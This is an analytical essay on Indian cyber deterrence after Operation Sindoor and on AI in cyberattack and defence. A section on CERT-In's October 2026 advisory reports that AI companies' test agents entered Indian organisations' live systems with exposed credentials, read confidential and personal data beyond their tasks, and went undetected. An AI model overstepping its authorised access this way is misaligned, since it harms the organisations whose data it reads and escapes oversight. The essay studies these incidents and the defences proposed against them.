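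Patil thinks denial worked reasonably well. He says two CERT-In advisories, CIAD-2025-0018 and CIAD-2025-0019, came "just days after" Pahalgam and prevented large-scale disruption. The dates do not support this. Samuel and Sharma date the first, for small and medium-sized businesses, to 10 May, and say one for larger industries followed. By then the worst of the attacks had passed and the two countries were agreeing to stop fighting. According to Mondaq's summary, the advisory to industry asked companies for stronger passwords and tighter control over access to their systems. Few large companies could make such changes in a day or two.

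CERT-In warned banks separately, and the government had stepped up its monitoring of critical infrastructure by 7 May. But Sharma gives most of the credit to defences India had built over many years, a more convincing explanation. The attackers' limits probably mattered too. Samuel and Sharma judge the Pakistani groups less advanced than China's, which exploit flaws that have no fix yet and break into suppliers to reach their customers.

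Deterrence by denial is supposed to persuade attackers that trying is pointless, but in 2025 they kept trying, even after the ceasefire. Strong defences may have discouraged a more ambitious attack on the power grid, though nobody outside the attackers' circle could know. The public evidence shows that India defended itself well against fairly simple attacks, but not that it deterred anyone.

Patil thinks India has the capability to punish but used it "reactively rather than proactively". He attributes the attacks on Pakistani targets to "Indian cyber groups", then concludes that India "exercised punitive cyber measures". That conclusion needs evidence that the government directed or at least approved of these groups, and he gives none. Sharma found little public information about India's offensive operations beyond a post on X in which the armed forces' joint headquarters praised the forces'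 technological superiority in space, cyber and electronic warfare. The attacks were a poor warning if Pakistan could not tell whether the Indian state or volunteers were behind them.

Patil names entanglement and norms but does not apply them to the conflict. Entanglement offered little deterrence, since India had withdrawn Pakistan's most-favoured-nation trade status in 2019. Norms are more promising. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that Pakistan published its view of how international law applies in cyberspace in 2023, while India has published nothing similar. Publishing one would be an easy way for India to communicate what it considers unacceptable. It would also fit Patil's 2023 proposal for a common Asia-Pacific position on state behaviour.

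### The military's cyber doctrine

India had no public doctrine for cyber operations when Basu (2022), in *India's International Cyber Operations*, surveyed its policies for the UN's disarmament research institute. The army, navy and air force had each written about cyberwarfare without setting clear goals or red lines. The Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations (JDCO), which the military released in declassified form on 7 August 2025, partly filled this gap. It sets out a single approach for the three services and combines defensive with offensive operations, according to FORCE's *CDS Releases Declassified Versions of Joint Doctrines for Cyberspace Operations* (2025).

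Patil says the doctrine covers both main forms of deterrence, denial and punishment. For denial, it calls for "multi-layered resilience" and defences good enough to make an adversary doubt that an attack is worthwhile. For punishment, it introduces "Cyber Deterrence Operations", which can deceive an adversary or disrupt, degrade or destroy its systems. India may use these in response to any hostile act against its sovereignty, even one that involves no hacking.

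Patil thinks the doctrine "appeared to incorporate lessons from Operation Sindoor", but this is doubtful. The Tribune's *CDS releases declassified joint doctrines on cyberspace, amphibious operations* reported that the military had formally released it in 2024 and only made it public in 2025. It could contain lessons from Sindoor only if someone revised it before publication.

Patil first objects that the doctrine responds to attacks rather than taking the initiative. But deterrence by punishment is a threat to respond, so it requires a doctrine of response. He also does not say what a proactive posture would involve. It could mean disrupting hackers' servers before they attack, or establishing access to Pakistani networks for later use. The second would closely resemble what India suspects China of doing in India's power grid.

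The doctrine has a different weakness, which Patil doesn't address. He says it communicates "unambiguously" that India will always respond to cyberattacks that imperil its sovereignty, but he also describes it as treating cyber operations as a response option, which does not commit India to using them. He also cites no definition of an attack that imperils sovereignty.

His second objection, that the doctrine leaves out civilian critical infrastructure, is stronger. In a war, an attacker may well prefer a power company or a bank to an army network. The doctrine puts partnership with private companies at the centre of its strategy, according to an Economic Times report in a press digest from DRDO (2025), the defence ministry's research organisation. But that report is about using the companies' expertise, not taking responsibility for defending their networks. Chinmayee Srinath, in *Review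 of India's Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations*, finds another gap and asks for an implementation plan with deadlines and named institutions.

### Naming the attacker

Patil considers it very important that Maharashtra Cyber publicly named Pakistan. Indian agencies rarely name the country behind an attack, and it was an American company that exposed the power-grid intrusions. He hopes the 2025 announcement will mark a change of policy, because a government cannot punish or shame an attacker it will not name.

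But the announcement is a weak model. Patil says the attackers routed their traffic through Bangladesh, Morocco and Indonesia to hide its Pakistani origin. ThePrint's account of the agency's briefing instead lists Bangladesh and an Indonesian group among the sources of the attacks, and one of the seven groups calls itself Mysterious Bangladesh. The agency described the hackers as "Pakistan-allied", which could mean that Pakistan paid them or that they sympathised with it. Maharashtra Cyber is also a state police unit and does not speak for the national government on foreign policy.

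A criminal case shows how easily such assumptions can go wrong. India's National Investigation Agency is investigating attempted DDoS attacks on 54 central government websites during the operation. In August 2026 it searched five places across India, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA searches five locations in cyberattack case during Op Sindoor* (2026). Mann describes two suspects, an 18-year-old from Gujarat and a juvenile, allegedly linked to a Telegram group called Anonsec. No court has tested the allegations yet, and one case does not clear the Pakistani groups. But anyone who attributed these attacks to Pakistan because of their timing would probably have been wrong about who carried them out.

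Skilled attackers can also pose as someone else. Pytlak describes how Turla, a Russian state-linked group, allegedly broke into the servers of the Pakistani group SideCopy to reach data stolen from Indian military networks, making Russian spying look Pakistani. After the 2019 breach at the Kudankulam nuclear plant, some analysts suspected Pakistan, but the technical evidence pointed to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

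The JDCO acknowledges that attribution may sometimes be impossible and lists it as a capability the military still lacks. Patil accepts these difficulties but still insists on publicly naming attackers. This would be safer under Pytlak's proposal that both countries publish an attribution policy setting out how much evidence they require. Outsiders could then judge an accusation on its merits, and Indian officials would have a reason to wait when the evidence was thin.

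### Ambiguity and escalation

Patil's broadest recommendation is that India should replace strategic ambiguity in cyberspace, which leaves adversaries unsure how it would respond, with clarity. He thinks ambiguity has served India well in nuclear matters but does not suit cyberspace, because adversaries exploit weak signals and AI will make it more harmful to leave red lines undeclared.

The argument is partly right, since a state cannot respect a red line it does not know about, but a published line also shows an adversary how much it can get away with. In an essay for NatStrat, Dasaka argues that China deliberately keeps its intrusions below the threshold of armed attack, where India's conventional threats do not apply. A red line at that threshold would not cover these intrusions, and a much lower one would commit India to answering every minor intrusion.

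Clarity also makes mistaken attribution more dangerous. Pakistan said in its 2021 cybersecurity policy that it will treat a cyberattack on its critical infrastructure as an act of aggression. India's doctrine now allows a cyber response to any hostile act against its sovereignty. If a third party attacked a nuclear facility in either country during a crisis, both governments would face pressure to act before investigators knew who was responsible. The Pakistani think tank CISS has examined the JDCO as a possible source of instability in a crisis.

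Samuel and Sharma cite other scholars who doubt that cyberattacks lead to armed conflict, and some who think they can help states de-escalate by letting them show force without killing anyone. The events of 2025 are consistent with this view, since there is no public evidence that hacking pushed either side to escalate. They are a weak test of it, though, because the hackers caused no serious damage.

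India could reduce the danger by stating which effects it will not tolerate, such as a blackout or a hospital shutdown, without committing to a particular response. Pytlak also recommends a cyber hotline between the two governments, so that each could ask about an attack before retaliating. Patil does not discuss a hotline, but it would fit his preference for clear communication.

### The unreleased strategy

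Patil expects the National Cyber Security Strategy (NCSS) to connect military and civilian defence, and urges the government to release it soon. A task force began work on it in 2019. According to Basu, the government planned to publish it in March 2020 but delayed it because of the pandemic. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, the task force had submitted a draft, but the strategy was still unpublished in September 2025. It had not been released when Patil wrote in May 2026.

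There is no public sign of a release since then. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that India had a "nationwide integrated and coordinated framework" for cybersecurity. Prokerala's *Govt institutes framework to strengthen cybersecurity after e‑rickshaw battery misuse* (2026) reported that he described it by listing existing agencies, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator, CERT-In and NCIIPC. The government is preparing a separate strategy for the financial sector, with more than 50 recommendations on matters such as AI risks and common standards for reporting incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*. That strategy would not cover power companies or hospitals.

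Releasing the NCSS might not close the gap that worries Patil. When the task force asked the public for comments in 2019, it proposed strengthening India's networks and institutions and pooling resources. Basu could not tell from the request whether the strategy would cover operations against foreign networks. Patil also calls for "civil-military fusion" without saying who would be in charge. To be useful in another conflict, the strategy would have to specify whether the armed forces or a civilian agency leads when hackers attack a power company, and who decides whether India retaliates.

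## AI in attack and defence, 2023 to 2026

Patil's case for declaring red lines rests partly on his prediction, near the end of *Operation Sindoor at One*, that AI "will sharpen every existing weakness". He gives AI one paragraph, some of which can be tested against the events of 2026. In October, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of Indian organisations. For much of the year, officials and analysts argued over whether India needed an American AI model that finds flaws in software.

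### How Patil's view developed

Patil and Scholz mentioned AI in only one sentence of their May 2023 G20 brief on ransomware, saying that chatbots had made advanced ransomware easier to develop. They had already explained in the brief that criminals could lease ransomware instead of writing it, and chatbots reduced the skill needed a little further.

The following February, ORF published *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, which Patil edited with Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan. ORF lists it under AI, cybersecurity and nuclear security. Patil's role as editor shows that he was interested in these subjects, but not what he thought about AI and hacking.

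Patil's next article on AI, written with his ORF colleague Sauradeep Bag for Deccan Herald in early 2025, was about the economics of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful AI model cheaply. They argue that American limits on chip sales forced Chinese firms to become more efficient, and so export controls are "not a silver bullet". They see no structural reason why India could not build such a model too, "except for inertia". DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than they suggest, because nobody knows what Chinese firms would have built with more chips. Patil and Bag welcome cheap AI because it helps poorer countries. They do not mention that it also helps criminals, although Patil had hinted at this in his sentence on ransomware.

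In ORF's *Expanding national security risks from foreign-manufactured hardware* (2025), Patil and Ayyappan Rajesh, a specialist in wireless security, describe weaknesses in internet-connected devices. The paper does not discuss AI, but attackers using AI could exploit these weaknesses. Smart meters, payment terminals and vehicle trackers are often badly secured, and Chinese companies dominate the supply of many components. In November 2023 a flaw in the tracking systems of several Indian carmakers exposed more than 600 vehicles. Six months later, a flaw at a parking company with over 8 million users exposed names, number plates and parking locations.

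These cases fit the article's title poorly, because the companies were Indian and Patil and Rajesh do not show that foreign parts caused either flaw. They have better evidence from Britain, where flaws in cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision allowed the cameras to send video to servers in China. Patil and Rajesh want India to restrict Chinese devices in places such as power grids and defence sites, and to make Indian manufacturers provide a bill of materials listing the components and software in each device.

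The bill of materials is the better supported of the two proposals, because it helps wherever a device was made. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an operator with such a list can quickly find every device that contains that component. CERT-In's *Advisories* page now links to technical guidelines on these lists for software, hardware and AI systems, but guidelines are weaker than the legal requirement Patil and Rajesh proposed.

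By May 2026 Patil's claim had become much broader. He wrote that state-sponsored hackers had already "weaponised" generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and that agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, was also changing the threat. Patil says almost nothing in these articles about using AI for defence, and his phrase "every existing weakness" looks too strong because a tool that finds and fixes flaws faster would reduce some weaknesses.

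### The Sindoor deepfakes and Patil's three effects

Patil expects AI to make attribution harder and disinformation harder to counter, and to increase the downsides of keeping red lines undeclared. He does not explain how, but he gives one example, which involves deepfakes. These are realistic videos, images or recordings fabricated with AI, usually to show a real person saying or doing something they never did. Patil writes that Pakistan circulated deepfake videos of Indian leaders during Operation Sindoor. The videos were part of a wider disinformation campaign, mostly on X, which Chinese accounts often amplified.

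Patil does not describe any of the videos, say how many people saw them or explain how he traced them to Pakistan. He also accepts that neither the hacking nor the disinformation changed the course of the fighting. The deepfakes therefore illustrate a danger but are not evidence that it has already done much harm.

They do show why attribution could get harder. Investigators need to know who made a video as well as who shared it, and a government, a hired company or a teenager could all use the same tools. Chinese accounts that spread a Pakistani video may be following orders or simply enjoying India's embarrassment. Hackers could also become harder to identify, because analysts recognise groups partly by habits such as reused code or clumsy English in phishing emails, and AI can write both afresh each time. But hackers who use AI still need servers, which can leave clues. Recorded Future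 found RedEcho in India's power grid by tracing the group's servers.

AI's effect on disinformation is easier to see. Some of the falsehoods of May 2025 needed no AI. Anyone could type that Pakistan had hit India's power grid, and the grid's operators could deny it. A fake video of a minister takes longer to refute, because checkers must find the original footage or look for signs of manipulation while copies spread. Once people expect deepfakes, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. According to an essay for NatStrat, generative AI is likely to increase the scale and sophistication of campaigns against India's internal cohesion.

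Patil's less obvious point is about red lines. If India has never said what it would treat as a serious attack, Pakistan will find it harder to dismiss a forged video of a minister threatening retaliation, because it has no published position to compare the video with. AI also makes it easier for hackers to test how much India will tolerate. However, a declared red line would not help against a fake video of a burning power station, and could make matters worse because the public would know that India had promised to respond to such an attack.

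The armed forces have begun to treat hacking and propaganda as a single subject. In November 2026 their joint headquarters held a two-day seminar on "Cyber-Enabled Cognitive Warfare", according to Prokerala's *Defence experts discuss evolving threats, including AI, cyber landscape* (2026). The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the head of the Defence Cyber Agency both attended, which is a small step towards the civil-military cooperation that Patil wants.

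### AI agents in Indian systems

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In issued a critical advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. In *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, for the Washington think tank CSIS, Goswamy (2026) describes the subject of the advisory as India's first disclosed cyber incident in which an AI agent, rather than a human, carried out the attack, but CERT-In describes several incidents of two very different kinds.

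Some AI companies told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations while being tested on the open internet. The agents got in using passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for instance in public code repositories, or through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They then read business records, including personal data and confidential material, though nobody had authorised this as part of their tasks.

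Criminals were behind the others, using freely available AI hacking tools in a campaign to make money from Indian organisations. The tools cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage from days to a few hours, and several agents could work in parallel. Victims that only partly fixed their systems suffered a second, larger attack within days.

CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses "conventional", and Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) also describes them as old and well known. This supports Patil. A password left in public code was always a risk, but a human attacker might never have found it. CERT-In saw agents find and use the same exposed password in separate operations, so organisations can no longer rely on going unnoticed.

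AI also makes slow patching more dangerous. A software update changes the faulty part of a program, so attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers now use AI for this comparison, which leaves organisations less time to update. Slow patching was already a risk in 2017, when WannaCry hit organisations that had missed an update, but a delay that would once have done no harm may now be enough to let an attacker in.

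Detection was the worst failure. None of the organisations that the test agents entered noticed them, and CERT-In learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and came forward. In *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents*, Aryan (2026) reports that experts think companies still cannot see everything that happens on their networks. The experts recommend giving each agent only the access it needs and requiring human oversight of tasks with serious or irreversible consequences.

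CERT-In discovered the criminal campaign through its own searches and forensic work, so the case is a partial exception to Patil's complaint that Indian agencies leave such discoveries to foreign companies.

The runaway tests fit Patil's account less well, because no hostile state or criminal ordered them, and a threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that nobody intended. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, had argued a month earlier that an AI system in a poorly bounded environment can do harm without malicious intent. It recommends treating a test agent with internet access as a high-risk insider and using technical barriers, rather than written instructions, to keep it away from real networks. India can tell its own companies to do this, but the organisations in CERT-In's advisory had no control over the tests that reached them.

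These incidents also make attribution harder in a way Patil does not discuss. If a stray agent entered a power company's network during a crisis with Pakistan, officials might mistake it for an enemy operation. The AI company could correct the mistake, but only after finding the intrusion in its records. In the cases CERT-In describes, the companies reported voluntarily. A requirement to report quickly would be more reliable, though India would probably need the cooperation of the companies' home governments to enforce it.

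### Who can use Mythos?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found previously undetected flaws in major operating systems. Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* explains that Mythos can also connect separate flaws that people would struggle to link. Several minor flaws can together allow a serious break-in.

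Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix flaws before attackers exploited them. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, described the group as entirely American. It considered India exposed, partly because the country hosts more than 2,100 global capability centres, where multinational companies run technology and business operations.

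The Indian government decided to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos. After a review led by the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, it raised the matter in talks with the United States, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. Patil's May article does not mention Mythos.

In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, the technology-policy analyst Pranesh Prakash calls this response "deeply misguided". He argues that pleading for a proprietary American product gives up India's digital sovereignty and will not improve its defences. He suggests that safety may lie in more open-source resources, which anyone can inspect and use without a foreign company's permission.

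Prakash has a point about the publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it. But he agrees that the most advanced models upend traditional cybersecurity. The October incidents support both parts of his position. AI-assisted attacks were a real threat, but the criminals used freely available tools, and the attacks succeeded in India because of ordinary mistakes that could have been fixed without access to Mythos. The incidents also show a problem with his alternative, because open-source tools are as available to criminals as to defenders.

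How much India gains from Mythos depends on whose software it is used to examine. When an American company uses it to fix a widely used operating system, Indian users can install the update without access to Mythos. Access would be most useful for software that only Indian banks or government departments run, because nobody abroad is likely to check it. For old systems, the main difficulty may be fixing flaws rather than finding them. A power company gains little from learning about more flaws if the manufacturer no longer supplies updates. In *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief for the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, Pradhan (2026) warns about unequal access but recommends that India update or replace the legacy systems in its critical infrastructure.

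Reports conflict over who in India now has access to Mythos. In early June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India, according to ThreatCluster (2026), which summarises reports in Hindustan Times and India Today. Shah writes in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Expands into India's Critical Sectors*, an article on a stock-market site, that the Indian recipients include government and private bodies. On 5 December, however, Jay Chaudhry, founder of the American security company Zscaler, said that India was not at a disadvantage "without access" to Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *India must secure critical infrastructure against AI cyberattacks* (2026).

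Most likely, a limited number of Indian organisations received access in June, while most of the country still has none. Chaudhry may have been speaking about India in general. His remark is not good evidence that Anthropic withdrew the access it had granted, but the June reports do not show which organisations are using the model today. Chaudhry also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Zscaler sells the "zero-trust" security he recommends. Zero-trust systems check every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside a network.

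Even with access to Mythos, India depends on a foreign company, Anthropic, which decides which organisations may use the model and can later reverse those decisions. India has long relied on foreign software and hardware, as Patil and Rajesh warned, but a supplier has closer control over an AI model that it runs remotely. Chaudhry wants India to develop its own models, and Patil and Bag had made an economic case for doing so in 2025. An Indian model would reduce this dependence only if it were good enough at finding flaws to replace the foreign one.

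### The government's measures

CERT-In issued a high-severity warning about advanced AI models on 26 April 2026. It said the models could find flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. A month later, CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint for reducing exposure to AI-assisted attacks. It covers defence against attackers and the safe adoption of AI systems, and includes a roadmap for putting the advice into practice. The agency also lists 15 basic controls for small and medium-sized businesses, which seldom have their own security teams.

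The government wants defenders to use AI too. According to Visit in Rajasthan's *India needs AI to fight AI as cyber threats grow*, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Navin Kumar Singh, said in May that manual defences might no longer be enough and that India needed AI-powered protection for critical infrastructure. Patil's account does not cover this. Critical infrastructure needs protection most, but it is also where AI will be hardest to adopt. Speakers at a symposium described in ORF's *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2026) noted that the old systems behind this infrastructure are an obstacle to adopting AI, and that a malfunctioning AI system could damage public trust.

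Most of these measures are advice. The October incidents suggest that many organisations had not taken even basic precautions, so more guidance may achieve little unless someone checks that organisations follow it. CERT-In can issue binding directions under the Information Technology Act. It could start by requiring operators of critical infrastructure to search for exposed passwords and replace them within a fixed time. That would be easier to enforce than a deadline for every software update, because a hospital or power company may need to test updates before installing them.
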